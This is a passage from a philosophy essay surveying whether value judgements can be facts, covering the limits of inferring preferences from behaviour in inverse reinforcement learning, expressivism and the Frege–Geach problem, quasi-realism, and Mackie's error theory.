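A woman might smoke every day, wish she didn't, and live among people who admire smokers. Even if she knew exactly what values her behaviour, her wishes and her community's opinions each reflected, she could still wonder whether she ought to stop. Hanson would probably reply that she is wondering what she would approve of after more thought, which is another attitude. If someone insists on "true real values" with no connection to facts like these, he writes, "I'm just not sure what you could possibly mean".

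A reader commenting on the essay objects that Hanson confuses what people value with what is valuable. The four-step argument already allows for facts about what people value. Hanson has challenged his opponents to explain what else they mean, but he hasn't shown that they can't. His practical advice doesn't depend on his being right about this. Someone who is unsure what she would approve of can learn something from her other choices, other people's intuitions, and the history that shaped her mind.

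The proposal also assumes that the best fit picks out one set of utilities, or at least a set of similar ones.

### Three explanations of a cup of tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it does not. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and tries to work out her reward function, a score for each action in each situation. They treat behaviour as the result of applying a planner to a reward function. The planner, p, turns any reward function, R, into a policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

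> p(R) = π

An agent's planner, which turns her values into behaviour, includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her policy, π, which is how she acts in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would not help.

Suppose the engineer who favours the dam picks tea over coffee 95 per cent of the time. A standard model of slightly unreliable choice is

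> chance of tea = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−kd))

where *d* is how much more she likes tea than coffee, and *k* is how reliably she chooses what she likes. The chance is 0.95 when *k* times *d* is about 2.94. But that isn't the only way to explain her choices.

| Her planner | What she likes | *k* | *d* | Chance of tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with occasional slips | Tea | 2.94 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Perverse, so that she tends to pick what she likes less | Coffee | −2.94 | −1 | 0.95 |
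| Habitual, so that she picks tea 19 times in 20 whatever she likes | Neither | Not used | 0 | 0.95 |

All three explanations predict the same orders, but the difference between them matters to a colleague who is buying her a drink and wants to please her. He should bring tea if the first is true, coffee if the second is, and whatever is nearest if the third is. He can't settle the question by asking her, because her answer is another action, and a perverse planner might get that backwards too.

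Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

They also cite an earlier theorem on how much harm this ignorance can do. Whatever the colleague does, there is some reward function on which her loss is at least half the largest possible loss. If her liking for each drink can range from −1 to 1, bringing the wrong one could leave her 2 points worse off. He can limit the expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, but he can't guarantee a lower one.

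### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Most people would dismiss the perverse planner as far-fetched and choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Solomonoff did. They point out that no planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because a short program can apply one to the other and recover π. But it is easy to construct absurd pairs that are hardly more complex than π:

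- a planner that ignores rewards and outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π specifies and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever π specifies and 0 for anything else

Each pair needs only a program for π and a few extra lines, so all of them are close to the minimum.

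The sensible pair also has an exact opposite. If p and R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is a planner that treats every reward as its negative. The two minus signs take very little code. If they added three bits, Solomonoff's weights would favour the sensible pair by eight to one. Considering only these two pairs, we would then have a credence of about 11 per cent that the engineer wants the reverse of everything we think she wants. Nothing she did could lower it, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. In a language that starts with "dislikes" and defines "likes" by adding a minus sign, the opposite pair might have the advantage, much as with "green" and "grue".

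The proof applies only to languages in which operations like these are short. We could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character name "0", but only if we already knew which pair was sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to describe a person's biases in great detail. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, which suggests that behaviour doesn't settle the question.

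The conjecture is the weakest part of their case. Even if the sensible pair is very complex, it may be the shortest way to generate such complicated behaviour. If the engineer's brain works by planning towards goals, the shortest program for π might do the same, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one because each contains π. But the argument about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture, so simplicity is still not a reliable way to tell what she wants from its opposite.

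*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to argue that people are closer to creatures of habit than to good planners. On this theory, people complete patterns they have learned from their society, and acting rationally is one of those patterns. The paper argues that this requires fewer assumptions than a basic drive to maximise utility together with a utility function for every context.

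### Ordinary underdetermination

Armstrong and Mindermann might seem to have rediscovered ordinary underdetermination, in which several theories fit the same evidence, as in the case of grue. Their construction has a counterpart in physics. Physics explains events by initial conditions and laws, but we could suppose instead that there are no initial conditions worth mentioning and a single law that lists everything that happens. Few people would conclude from this that physics needs normative assumptions.

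But physicists can change the starting conditions and keep the laws the same, for instance by dropping a ball from a different height. To do the same with the engineer, we would have to change what she likes without changing how she plans, and then check that we had succeeded. That check requires already knowing how to tell what she likes. And if two theories in physics agree about every possible experiment, it doesn't matter which one we use to build a dam. The colleague buying the drink needs to know which theory of the engineer's likes is correct, even if both predict the same behaviour.

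In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends reporting every conclusion that fits the data and some credible assumptions, as with the survey of the valley's families. If we assume nothing about the engineer's planner, how much she likes tea could fall anywhere on the scale from −1 to 1.

Economists have long known of a milder problem, which arises even if people plan well. Suppose a man walks to a café every morning. He might want the coffee, or he might enjoy each step of the walk. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that his behaviour stays the same if we add the following to his reward for each action:

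> β × (the expected value of *h* in his next situation) − (the value of *h* in his present situation)

Here β is the weight he gives to rewards one step later, and *h* can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. A trivial reward function, the logarithm of the probability with which he takes each action, also fits whatever he does. This function mixes what he likes now with what he expects to gain later.

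More observation can help distinguish between motives. If the café closes, a man who wanted coffee will stay at home, and a man who likes the walk will still go out. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine his rewards, up to a constant. But the proof assumes that we know how he plans. Without that assumption, we could also explain his behaviour in every environment by supposing that he acts against his own rewards or out of habit.

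### What the assumptions have to get right

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In their view, nobody could have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone.

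Inferring an agent's values from its behaviour can work well when the assumptions are reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. In this case, it seems safe to assume that most people choose their routes with some competence.

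The assumptions become riskier when people make systematic mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. But *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that irrationality can even make preferences easier to infer if the observer knows what kind of irrationality it is. The problem arises when the observer mistakes a bias for random error. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a much better one further away. An observer who expects only random mistakes will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better to her.

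An observer can also mistake a rational choice for an error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a fully rational person can look unreliable if she has to choose between options that she can't compare. The engineer may occasionally drink coffee because she prefers the taste of tea but the effect of coffee, and has no fixed way of weighing taste against effect.

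People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) first assumes only that a learner's average loss per choice eventually shrinks to zero. An observer can then identify her best option but cannot generally tell how much better it is. The paper then makes the stronger assumption that she comes to choose according to a formula like the one for tea, with a known *k* and increasingly accurate estimates of her own rewards. Under this assumption, how often she chooses an option also indicates how strongly she prefers it. If *k* is 1, choosing tea 95 per cent of the time indicates a reward gap of 2.94, and choosing it 99 per cent of the time indicates a gap of 4.60.

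An agent's choices also depend on its beliefs, which makes its values harder to infer. The engineer might choose tea only because she thinks coffee gives her headaches. We can sometimes infer beliefs if we already know what someone wants. In a study that Rawat and Rust cite, economists inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve by assuming that the players want to win. That assumption is uncontroversial, but the serves alone couldn't prove it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also treats behaviour as only partly revealing an agent's model of the world.

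Inferring most of someone's values correctly may not be enough if a powerful agent then acts on what was inferred. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), which takes Armstrong and Mindermann's result as established, gives the example of a railway junction with four possible settings. An agent could agree with people about three of them but give the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The crash becomes more likely as the agent gets better at achieving what it values.

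### Whether the missing assumptions are value judgements

Armstrong and Mindermann found a gap between two sorts of description, what a person does and what she wants. They describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem about "is" and "ought". This is misleading, because "she prefers tea" is a descriptive claim, which someone can accept without thinking that anybody ought to bring her tea. The result doesn't support step 3 either, since there may be a fact about a preference that can't be inferred from behaviour.

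Some of the missing information might come from looking inside the agent. In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. If we could read her program, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below. We would still have to know that the quantity labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the quantities in a brain aren't labelled at all.

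Since the 1970s, philosophers have studied a similar problem called "radical interpretation", in which an interpreter must work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Donald Davidson allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour, and proposes a version for AI that starts from a system's computations. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a rule for inferring preferences from it.

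Such a rule need not be a value judgement. Desires also direct attention and produce pleasure, as Sinhababu pointed out. If the engineer looks forward to tea, enjoys it and is disappointed when it runs out, a single desire for tea is a good explanation of all three, just as one temperature explains the readings on several thermometers. It is hard to see what "likes" would mean if we still insisted that she really likes coffee and that her pleasure is perverse as well.

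This doesn't help when the signs conflict, as they do for the smoker, whose cravings and choices go against her considered wishes. We could call the craving a preference and the wish a pose, or call the wish a preference and the craving a defect in her planning. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, argues that human minds don't divide neatly into values and beliefs. It gives the example of people who resist evidence because it comes from their political opponents. If the essay is right, there may be no fact about which way of dividing a mind is correct.

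Armstrong's later essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares ascribing preferences to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, treating something as having beliefs and goals in order to predict it. Armstrong, however, wants to find people's preferences so that somebody can satisfy them. We could use either description of the smoker to predict how many cigarettes she will smoke tomorrow. But someone who wants to help her has to decide whether to give more weight to the craving or to the wish to stop, and in that case "normative" does seem to be the right word for the assumption.

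## How value judgements could have meaning without being true or false

Even if we knew everything the two engineers wanted, we would still have to interpret what they say. People understand the sentence "the government ought not to build the dam", deny it, wonder about it and draw conclusions from it. On the non-cognitivist version of step 3, the sentence is neither true nor false, so a non-cognitivist has to explain what it means and how people can reason with it.

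### Ayer's exclamation marks

A. J. Ayer gave the bluntest explanation in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), arguing by elimination. "Wrong" can't mean "disapproved of by me", because a person can admit without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is wrong. For a similar reason, it can't mean "fails to produce the most happiness". It also can't name a special property known by intuition. When two people's intuitions conflict, no observation could decide between them, so on the verification theory of meaning, a claim about such a property would state nothing.

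For Ayer, the remaining possibility was that "wrong" adds nothing to what a sentence states. "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing. It is like writing "Stealing money!!", where the exclamation marks show a special sort of moral disapproval. Ayer added that moral words can also work as commands. "Duty" is the most forceful, while "good" is little more than a suggestion.

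G. E. Moore had objected that subjectivism makes disputes about value impossible. Ayer admitted that his own theory had the same consequence, but denied that such disputes ever happen. He thought that people who seem to be arguing about value are really arguing about the motives for an action or its effects. Each hopes that an opponent with a similar upbringing will come to feel as they do once he knows the facts. When that fails, Ayer wrote, "we finally resort to mere abuse". The engineers already agree on every forecast, so on Ayer's account they have reached the point where argument fails.

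The test for meaning in the first edition of Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* turned out to exclude nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* explains. A sentence passed if, combined with other premises, it entailed an observation that those premises didn't entail alone. For example, "stealing is wrong" and "if stealing is wrong, the river gauge reads three metres" together entail a gauge reading. The second sentence alone doesn't entail that reading, so "stealing is wrong" passes.

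Ayer tightened the test ten years later, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church defeated the new version. Let O₁, O₂ and O₃ be unrelated observation reports, and let S be any sentence at all. Church constructed this sentence:

> Either O₁ is false and O₂ is true, or O₃ is true and S is false.

If we add O₁, the first alternative is impossible, so O₃ follows and Church's sentence passes. If we add S instead, the second alternative is impossible, so O₂ follows and S passes too. (In the one case where this doesn't work, "not S" passes.)

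Without the verification theory, Ayer's argument by elimination has a gap, because "wrong" might name a property that no observation can reveal. But this doesn't refute emotivism, which is a claim about what people do with moral words and has other support. It explains why moral judgements usually come with motivation, and it doesn't require wrongness to be among the properties that science describes. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson reached a similar view by studying how people use ethical words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, he thought people use these words more to influence others than to inform them.

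### Disagreement in attitude

Stevenson also had a better account of what the engineers are doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he held that two people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't all be true, and in attitude when their attitudes can't all be satisfied. Both kinds of disagreement also require that someone wants to remove the difference. If two friends want to dine together, but one wants music and the other wants quiet, they disagree in attitude, although neither has said anything false.

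If the engineers both want to stop the floods as cheaply as possible, but only one thinks embankments would do that, they agree in attitude and disagree in belief. They agree in belief about the dam but disagree in attitude. Most real disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. In one of Stevenson's examples, a union and a company want different wages, but they also disagree about the cost of living and how much the company can afford. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, he thought attitudes were more important even here, because they determine which beliefs are relevant and the dispute lasts as long as the attitudes conflict.

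On this account, the engineers really disagree, even if neither sentence is true or false. Reasoning can help, since new beliefs often cause new attitudes, but Stevenson concluded that it may not be able to resolve some ethical disputes. Yale denied him tenure, apparently because of this conclusion.

But clashing attitudes are not enough to make a disagreement moral. Streumer (2020), in *Are There Moral Truths?*, points out that if I like peanut butter and you don't, I may buy it and you may throw it in the bin. When a Nazi admires Hitler, by contrast, we think the Nazi is mistaken. Emotivists therefore have to say what is special about moral attitudes, just as cognitivists have to say what makes a belief a moral one.

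### Hare's universal prescriptions

R. M. Hare's theory suggests one difference between moral judgements and tastes. Someone who dislikes peanut butter isn't committed to any view about whether other people should eat it. But on Hare's view moral judgements are universal prescriptions, so someone who calls an act wrong also condemns similar acts that would benefit her.

Hare thought that words like "good" also have a descriptive meaning, which varies with the context. An accountant who calls a dam good may imply that it was cheap, and a biologist may imply that it lets fish through. Both are commending the dam, and Hare thought this commendation was the constant and more basic part of the meaning.

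The theory also explains why two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If it is wrong for Stan to lie to his teacher but not to his mother, something else must distinguish the two lies. A realist who believes in irreducible moral properties has to explain why they depend on other properties in this way. Hare needs only the idea that it is inconsistent to condemn one thing and not another exactly like it. But consistency doesn't settle much about the dam. An engineer who is willing to have her own family moved for a similar project can consistently prescribe moving the families in the valley.

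Hare also noticed that sentences can have logical relations without being true or false. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "it is raining" together seem to yield the command "take an umbrella". So a non-cognitivist needn't accept that only true or false sentences can occur in valid arguments. But moral sentences can come after either "if" or "then", and commands can't. Woods observes in *The Frege-Geach Problem* that a command can come after "then" but not after "if". "If there's beer, get me one" makes sense, but "if get me a beer, there's beer" does not.

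### Geach's little brother

The British philosopher Peter Geach used a moral sentence after "if" to construct the best-known objection to non-cognitivism. His example, from 1965, was:

1. If tormenting the cat is bad, it is bad to get your little brother to do it.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So it is bad to get your little brother to torment the cat.

The argument is valid. But suppose that "tormenting the cat is bad" means nothing more than disapproval of tormenting the cat. The words can express that disapproval in line 2, but not in line 1, because a boy who loves tormenting cats can accept line 1 without condemning anything. The same words would then have different meanings in the two premises, and the argument would be no better than one Woods suggests for comparison: Barclays is a bank, and banks are the shores of bodies of water, so Barclays is the shore of a body of water.

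Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem because Geach took the point from the German logician Gottlob Frege. Frege held that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. For example, "it is snowing" means the same on its own as it does in "if it is snowing, the kids will want to play outside". Cognitivists can say that Geach's moral sentence also has the same content in both places, and that the argument is valid because the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false. Non-cognitivists have to find something else that stays the same and explain the argument's validity in another way.

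The problem also arises outside conditionals, as when people wonder whether lying is wrong or fear that it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a man who fears that lying is wrong needn't be afraid of disapproving of it.

In 1970, Hare proposed that the meaning of a moral sentence is the kind of act it is suited for. "Tormenting the cat is bad" is suited to condemning even when nobody is using it to condemn, so its meaning stays constant. But Hare also needed a logic of such acts to explain why the argument is valid, and he didn't work one out.

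### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn offered an explanation of validity in 1984. He proposed that a moral conditional expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. In the version that Woods sets out, line 1 expresses disapproval of a combination, namely disapproving of tormenting the cat while not disapproving of getting your little brother to do it. Geach's argument then works like this:

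- A girl who accepts line 2 disapproves of tormenting the cat.
- If she also accepts line 1, she disapproves of having that attitude without disapproving of getting her brother to do it.
- If she doesn't accept line 3, she has exactly the combination of attitudes that she disapproves of.

Blackburn says such a person has a "fractured sensibility". The words "tormenting the cat is bad" are connected with the same attitude in both premises. Line 2 expresses that attitude, and line 1 is partly about it.

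Mark van Roojen found a counterexample. He replaces line 1 with "it is wrong to disapprove of tormenting the cat without also disapproving of getting your little brother to do it". On Blackburn's account, this expresses the same attitude as the conditional, so the new argument should also be valid. But it isn't, because the new premise is only a criticism of people who have a certain set of attitudes. Someone who accepted it along with line 2 but rejected line 3 would be guilty of a moral fault by her own standards, but she would not be contradicting herself. Woods adds that people don't always disapprove of their own inconsistency. Many suspect that their beliefs are inconsistent somewhere, and accept this as a consequence of having so many.

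In 1988, Blackburn replaced disapproval of attitudes with commitments. Someone who accepts "building the dam is wrong or building the embankments is wrong" is committed to disapproving of at least one of them, though not of either in particular. If she then decides that the embankments are fine, she has to disapprove of the dam. We can treat "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", so conditionals work the same way. Blackburn's account avoids van Roojen's counterexample and also covers sentences that combine a value judgement with a description, such as "building the dam is wrong or the forecasts are mistaken". But it assumes, without explaining why, that certain commitments conflict.

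### Gibbard's worlds and norms

Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher, explained the meaning of a judgement by what it rules out. An ordinary belief rules out possible worlds. For example, the belief that the wall leaks rules out every world in which it doesn't. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard proposed that a moral judgement rules out systems of norms, which are complete sets of rules that classify every act as required, permitted or forbidden. If we read "bad" as "forbidden", four kinds of system matter for Geach's argument.

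| Tormenting the cat | Getting your brother to do it | Consistent with line 1? | Consistent with line 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Yes | Yes |
| Forbidden | Not forbidden | No | Yes |
| Not forbidden | Forbidden | Yes | No |
| Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Yes | No |

Only the first kind of system is consistent with both premises, and it forbids getting your brother to torment the cat. Anyone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion has therefore ruled out every system. "Tormenting the cat is bad" has the same content in both premises, which the first two rows represent.

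Many moral judgements also depend on facts, so Gibbard pairs each possible world with each system of norms. "If the dam will empty the valley, building it is wrong" rules out every pair in which the dam will empty the valley and the norms don't forbid building it. If we then learn that the dam will empty the valley, the norms in every remaining pair forbid building it. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard used plans for every possible circumstance instead of norms.

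The method shows very well which judgements are consistent, but it doesn't show that the judgements are attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* points out that a realist could use the same pairs, treating each system as a hypothesis about which acts are really wrong. Ruling out a system would then be an ordinary belief.

Gibbard's method also describes people with complete plans, which nobody has. The philosopher James Dreier noticed that this makes it hard to distinguish indifference from indecision. An official who thinks either of two sites would be fine has reached a view, while one who can't decide between them has not. Woods thinks the method can be adapted to deal with this.

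### Three places for "not"

The word "not" seems simpler than "if", but it has caused expressivists as much trouble. Suppose that thinking stealing is wrong is simply disapproving of it. We can add "not" in three places to "Jack thinks stealing is wrong", but in only two to "Jack disapproves of stealing".

| What Jack thinks | What Jack disapproves of |
|---|---|
| Jack does not think that stealing is wrong | Jack does not disapprove of stealing |
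| Jack thinks that stealing is not wrong | ? |
| Jack thinks that not stealing is wrong | Jack disapproves of not stealing |

The missing attitude matters because "stealing is not wrong" contradicts "stealing is wrong". It can't be approval, since Jack can think stealing isn't wrong without being in favour of it. It can't just be a lack of disapproval either, because someone who has never thought about stealing also lacks disapproval.

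Blackburn says that the missing attitude is tolerance. Mark Schroeder, an American philosopher, asks why it should be inconsistent to tolerate something and disapprove of it. Two beliefs are inconsistent when their contents can't both be true. Tolerance and disapproval are different attitudes to the same thing, so their inconsistency can't be explained this way. Gibbard can say that "stealing is not wrong" rules out every system that forbids stealing, but he still has to explain what state of mind the sentence expresses and why it conflicts with thinking that stealing is wrong.

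Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept an infinite hierarchy of attitudes that conflict without further explanation. This seems to give up on explaining the conflicts, though Woods replies that some conflicts between different attitudes are familiar. For example, approving of an act plainly conflicts with disapproving of it, whatever the act is.

In *Being For* (2008), Schroeder tried to supply the missing explanation by adding a third place for "not". He supposed that "stealing is wrong" expresses being *for blaming* for stealing. There are then three distinct negations:

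- Jack is not for blaming for stealing.
- Jack is for not blaming for stealing.
- Jack is for blaming for not stealing.

Being for blaming and being for not blaming now conflict as two beliefs do, because they are the same attitude with inconsistent contents.

But Schroeder's theory also has to cover sentences that are half description, such as "stealing is wrong or stealing is fun". To do this with a single attitude, he had to suppose that "grass is green" expresses being for proceeding as if grass is green. Even after further complications, he doubted that the theory could be extended to tense, quantifiers and words like "might". If it did succeed, it would create a problem for the four-step argument. Ordinary beliefs would also consist of attitudes like those expressed by value judgements, so step 3 could no longer contrast value judgements with the beliefs in step 1 merely by calling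 the judgements attitudes.

Even a complete logic of attitudes might not show that following it is reasonable. Suppose the engineer believes that if building the dam is wrong, the courts will stop it. She then decides that building it is wrong, and concludes that the courts will stop it. This looks like ordinary reasoning, but if her decision only changed what she disapproves of, she has changed her forecast because her attitude changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the wishful thinking objection.

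### Hybrid theories

We can avoid most of these difficulties if moral sentences express beliefs as well as attitudes. In a theory Michael Ridge proposed in 2006, someone who says "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of anything that has a certain property F, and the belief that stealing has F. A utilitarian might take F to be failing to produce the most happiness, while a follower of Kant might take it to be violating people's autonomy.

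If "bad" works in the same way, line 1 of Geach's argument expresses the belief that if tormenting the cat has F, then so does getting your little brother to do it. Line 2 expresses the belief that tormenting the cat has F. The belief in line 3 follows by ordinary logic, and the same disapproval of F accompanies all three lines. The belief that stealing does *not* have F also provides the missing negation.

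But F depends on the speaker's attitudes. If these change halfway through an argument, F changes too, and Geach's charge of equivocation applies again. Two engineers who disapprove of different properties may also hold compatible beliefs. And a listener who doesn't know the speaker's attitudes can't tell which belief the speaker is expressing.

Other hybrid theorists hold that a moral word ascribes the same property whoever uses it, and they compare moral words to slurs. For example, when an American Southerner calls somebody a "yankee", he usually expresses both the belief that the person is from the North and a negative attitude. But slurs differ from moral words in reports of what other people think. If I use a slur in reporting Roy's opinion, I generally express my own contempt, whereas I can report that Sarah thinks cursing is wrong, and so attribute disapproval to her, without sharing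 it.

Hybrid theories also limit what we can conclude in step 3. If the engineer disapproves of whatever drives people from their homes, evidence can show that part of her moral judgement, the belief that the dam will do that, is false. Only her disapproval of driving people from their homes can't be corrected this way. Woods wonders whether a theory that relies so heavily on belief keeps what made non-cognitivism attractive.

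Philosophers still disagree about whether any of these solutions works, and even about what would count as a solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023) reports that some want a theory to show that certain moral inferences are valid, while others only want it to explain why people reason as they do. Woods finds none of the objections to Blackburn's and Gibbard's approaches conclusive, but says that expressivist theories of language are far less developed than the usual theories based on truth. So the Frege–Geach problem gives cognitivists an advantage, because they can explain Geach's argument in the same way as any other, but it hasn't refuted non-cognitivism.

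### How an expressivist can speak of moral truth

Many expressivists now say that moral judgements can be true. They rely on minimalism about truth, according to which "it is true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "stealing is wrong". Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher, proposed an early version in 1927. Minimalists hold that all we need to understand about truth is that "grass is green" is true if and only if grass is green, and so on for other sentences. They deny that truth is a substantial relation, such as correspondence, between a sentence and the world.

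Ayer thought that asserting something and calling it true amount to the same thing. As an emotivist, he also held that moral sentences are neither true nor false, so he had to deny that they make assertions. Later expressivists reversed this argument, reasoning that because people use moral sentences as assertions, those sentences can be true in the only sense in which anything is.

Some philosophers hoped that minimalism would also solve the Frege–Geach problem. If moral sentences can be true, we could explain "if" in the usual way, by saying how the truth of a conditional depends on the truth of its parts. Dreier replied by imagining that people say "Bob is hiyo" to get Bob's attention. This sentence looks like a description, and a minimalist can say that it is true if and only if Bob is hiyo. But we still don't know what "if Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means. So an expressivist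 seems to need something like Blackburn's or Gibbard's theory as well as minimalism.

Blackburn calls his position quasi-realism. He starts from attitudes and tries to justify talking as realists do about moral truth, properties, belief and knowledge. Suppose the engineer says that wiping out the fish would be wrong even if everyone, including him, stopped minding. A quasi-realist can take him to be expressing his present disapproval of wiping out the fish in that imagined situation. Similarly, Streumer explains that thinking the Nazi is mistaken could consist in disapproving of the Nazi's approval of Hitler.

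If quasi-realism succeeds, it becomes hard to say how it differs from realism. Dreier named this problem "creeping minimalism" in 2004. Minimalism about truth leads to minimalism about facts, properties and beliefs, until an expressivist can say everything a realist says. Some realists have also moved towards expressivism. Streumer describes "quietists", who say there are non-natural moral properties but mean only that some actions are permissible and others are not.

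Streumer tries to separate the positions with an example. Suppose that allowing euthanasia maximises happiness, and that everyone calls all acts that maximise happiness "permissible" and approves of them. Is that enough to make it true that euthanasia is permissible? Naturalist realists say yes. Most non-naturalists say no, because euthanasia would need the further property of being permissible. If quasi-realists say yes, non-naturalists will object that morality isn't really objective on the quasi-realist view. If they say no, they face the usual objections to non-natural properties.

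Dreier suggested comparing how each side explains moral belief. Both can say that the engineer believes that building the dam is wrong. To explain what this belief consists in, a realist will mention wrongness, while an expressivist will mention only attitudes or plans. This seems the most promising way to distinguish the two positions, though philosophers still dispute whether it works.

### What step 3 can claim

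Step 3 is the claim that a value judgement, if it isn't a moral belief, is an attitude that is neither true nor false. Ayer could accept this, but a quasi-realist can't. A quasi-realist who thinks that wiping out the fish is wrong also thinks it is *true* that this is wrong, and may add that its wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's attitude.

A defender of the argument could say instead that value judgements are true only in a minimal sense. But if minimalism is correct, "the wall leaks" is also true only in that sense, so this doesn't distinguish value judgements from factual ones.

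A better version of step 3 would be about explanation. A leak makes the alarms more likely, and the alarms raise the engineers' credences, so whether the wall leaks helps to explain whether they believe it does. Expressivists can deny that wrongness helps to explain moral judgements in this way. They would explain the engineer's opposition to the dam by his upbringing, his feelings and what he knows about the valley. Greater intelligence improves forecasts by making people's judgements more responsive to the facts they are about. If expressivists are right, it doesn't improve values in that way.

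It could still improve values in another sense. Suppose the engineer who favours the dam changes her mind after meeting the families. A quasi-realist who approves of changing one's mind in this way can say that her judgement is now better, and even that she has corrected a mistake. In saying so, he makes another value judgement, which someone who distrusts sympathy might reject.

Some realists could also accept the explanatory version of step 3. A non-naturalist may agree that wrongness causes nothing, including our beliefs about it, and still hold that wiping out the fish is wrong whatever anyone feels. So even if the explanatory claim is correct, it does not by itself show that there is no moral truth.

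## Whether any value judgement is true

Even if non-cognitivists are wrong, and "the dam should not be built" is true or false in the same way as "the wall leaks", every claim about what somebody ought to do might still be false. The best-known arguments for a view of this kind come from the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who introduced the name "error theory" in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977).

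### The two parts of error theory

*Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms* (Lossau, 2022) divides error theory into a denial that objective values exist and a claim about how we try to refer to them. The claim about meaning is roughly that calling an act wrong ascribes to it an objective property that gives everybody a reason not to do it, whatever they want. Error theorists then argue that nothing has this property. They need both parts, as the example of witches shows. There are no witches, because "witch" means someone with magical powers and nobody has any, but there would have been witches if the word had meant only an unpopular old woman.

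R. M. Hare doubted that there was anything here to argue about. He could see no difference between a world with objective values built into it and one in which those values have been annihilated, if people in both go on caring about the same things. Mackie replied that the two worlds differ in how people can come to care about something new. In the first, they could do so "merely by finding something out", whereas in the second a new concern is always a new development in someone's feelings. Step 4 of the four-step argument depends on the same contrast, and so does the question of whether the engineer who turned against the dam after meeting the families discovered that it was wrong.

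Philosophers now usually take error theory to mean that no moral judgement is true, or at least no judgement that an act is right or wrong. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that Mackie held a weaker view. By Berker's count, Mackie states his main thesis as "there are no objective values" forty-six times, and he never says that there are no moral values. In the second half of his book, Mackie also works out which moral principles people should adopt, which would be strange if he thought that nothing was right or wrong. Berker admits that one or two passages fit the usual reading better. On Berker's reading, "the dam should not be built" could be true because of human concerns, and the engineer would be mistaken only in assuming that it was *objectively* true.

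If there are no objective values, which view follows depends on how essential objectivity is to the meaning of moral words. People once thought whales were fish, and when they learned otherwise they did not conclude that there were no whales. The stronger error theory requires objectivity to be as essential to moral words as magic is to the word "witch", so that we cannot give it up and still be talking about the same thing.

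### The argument from relativity

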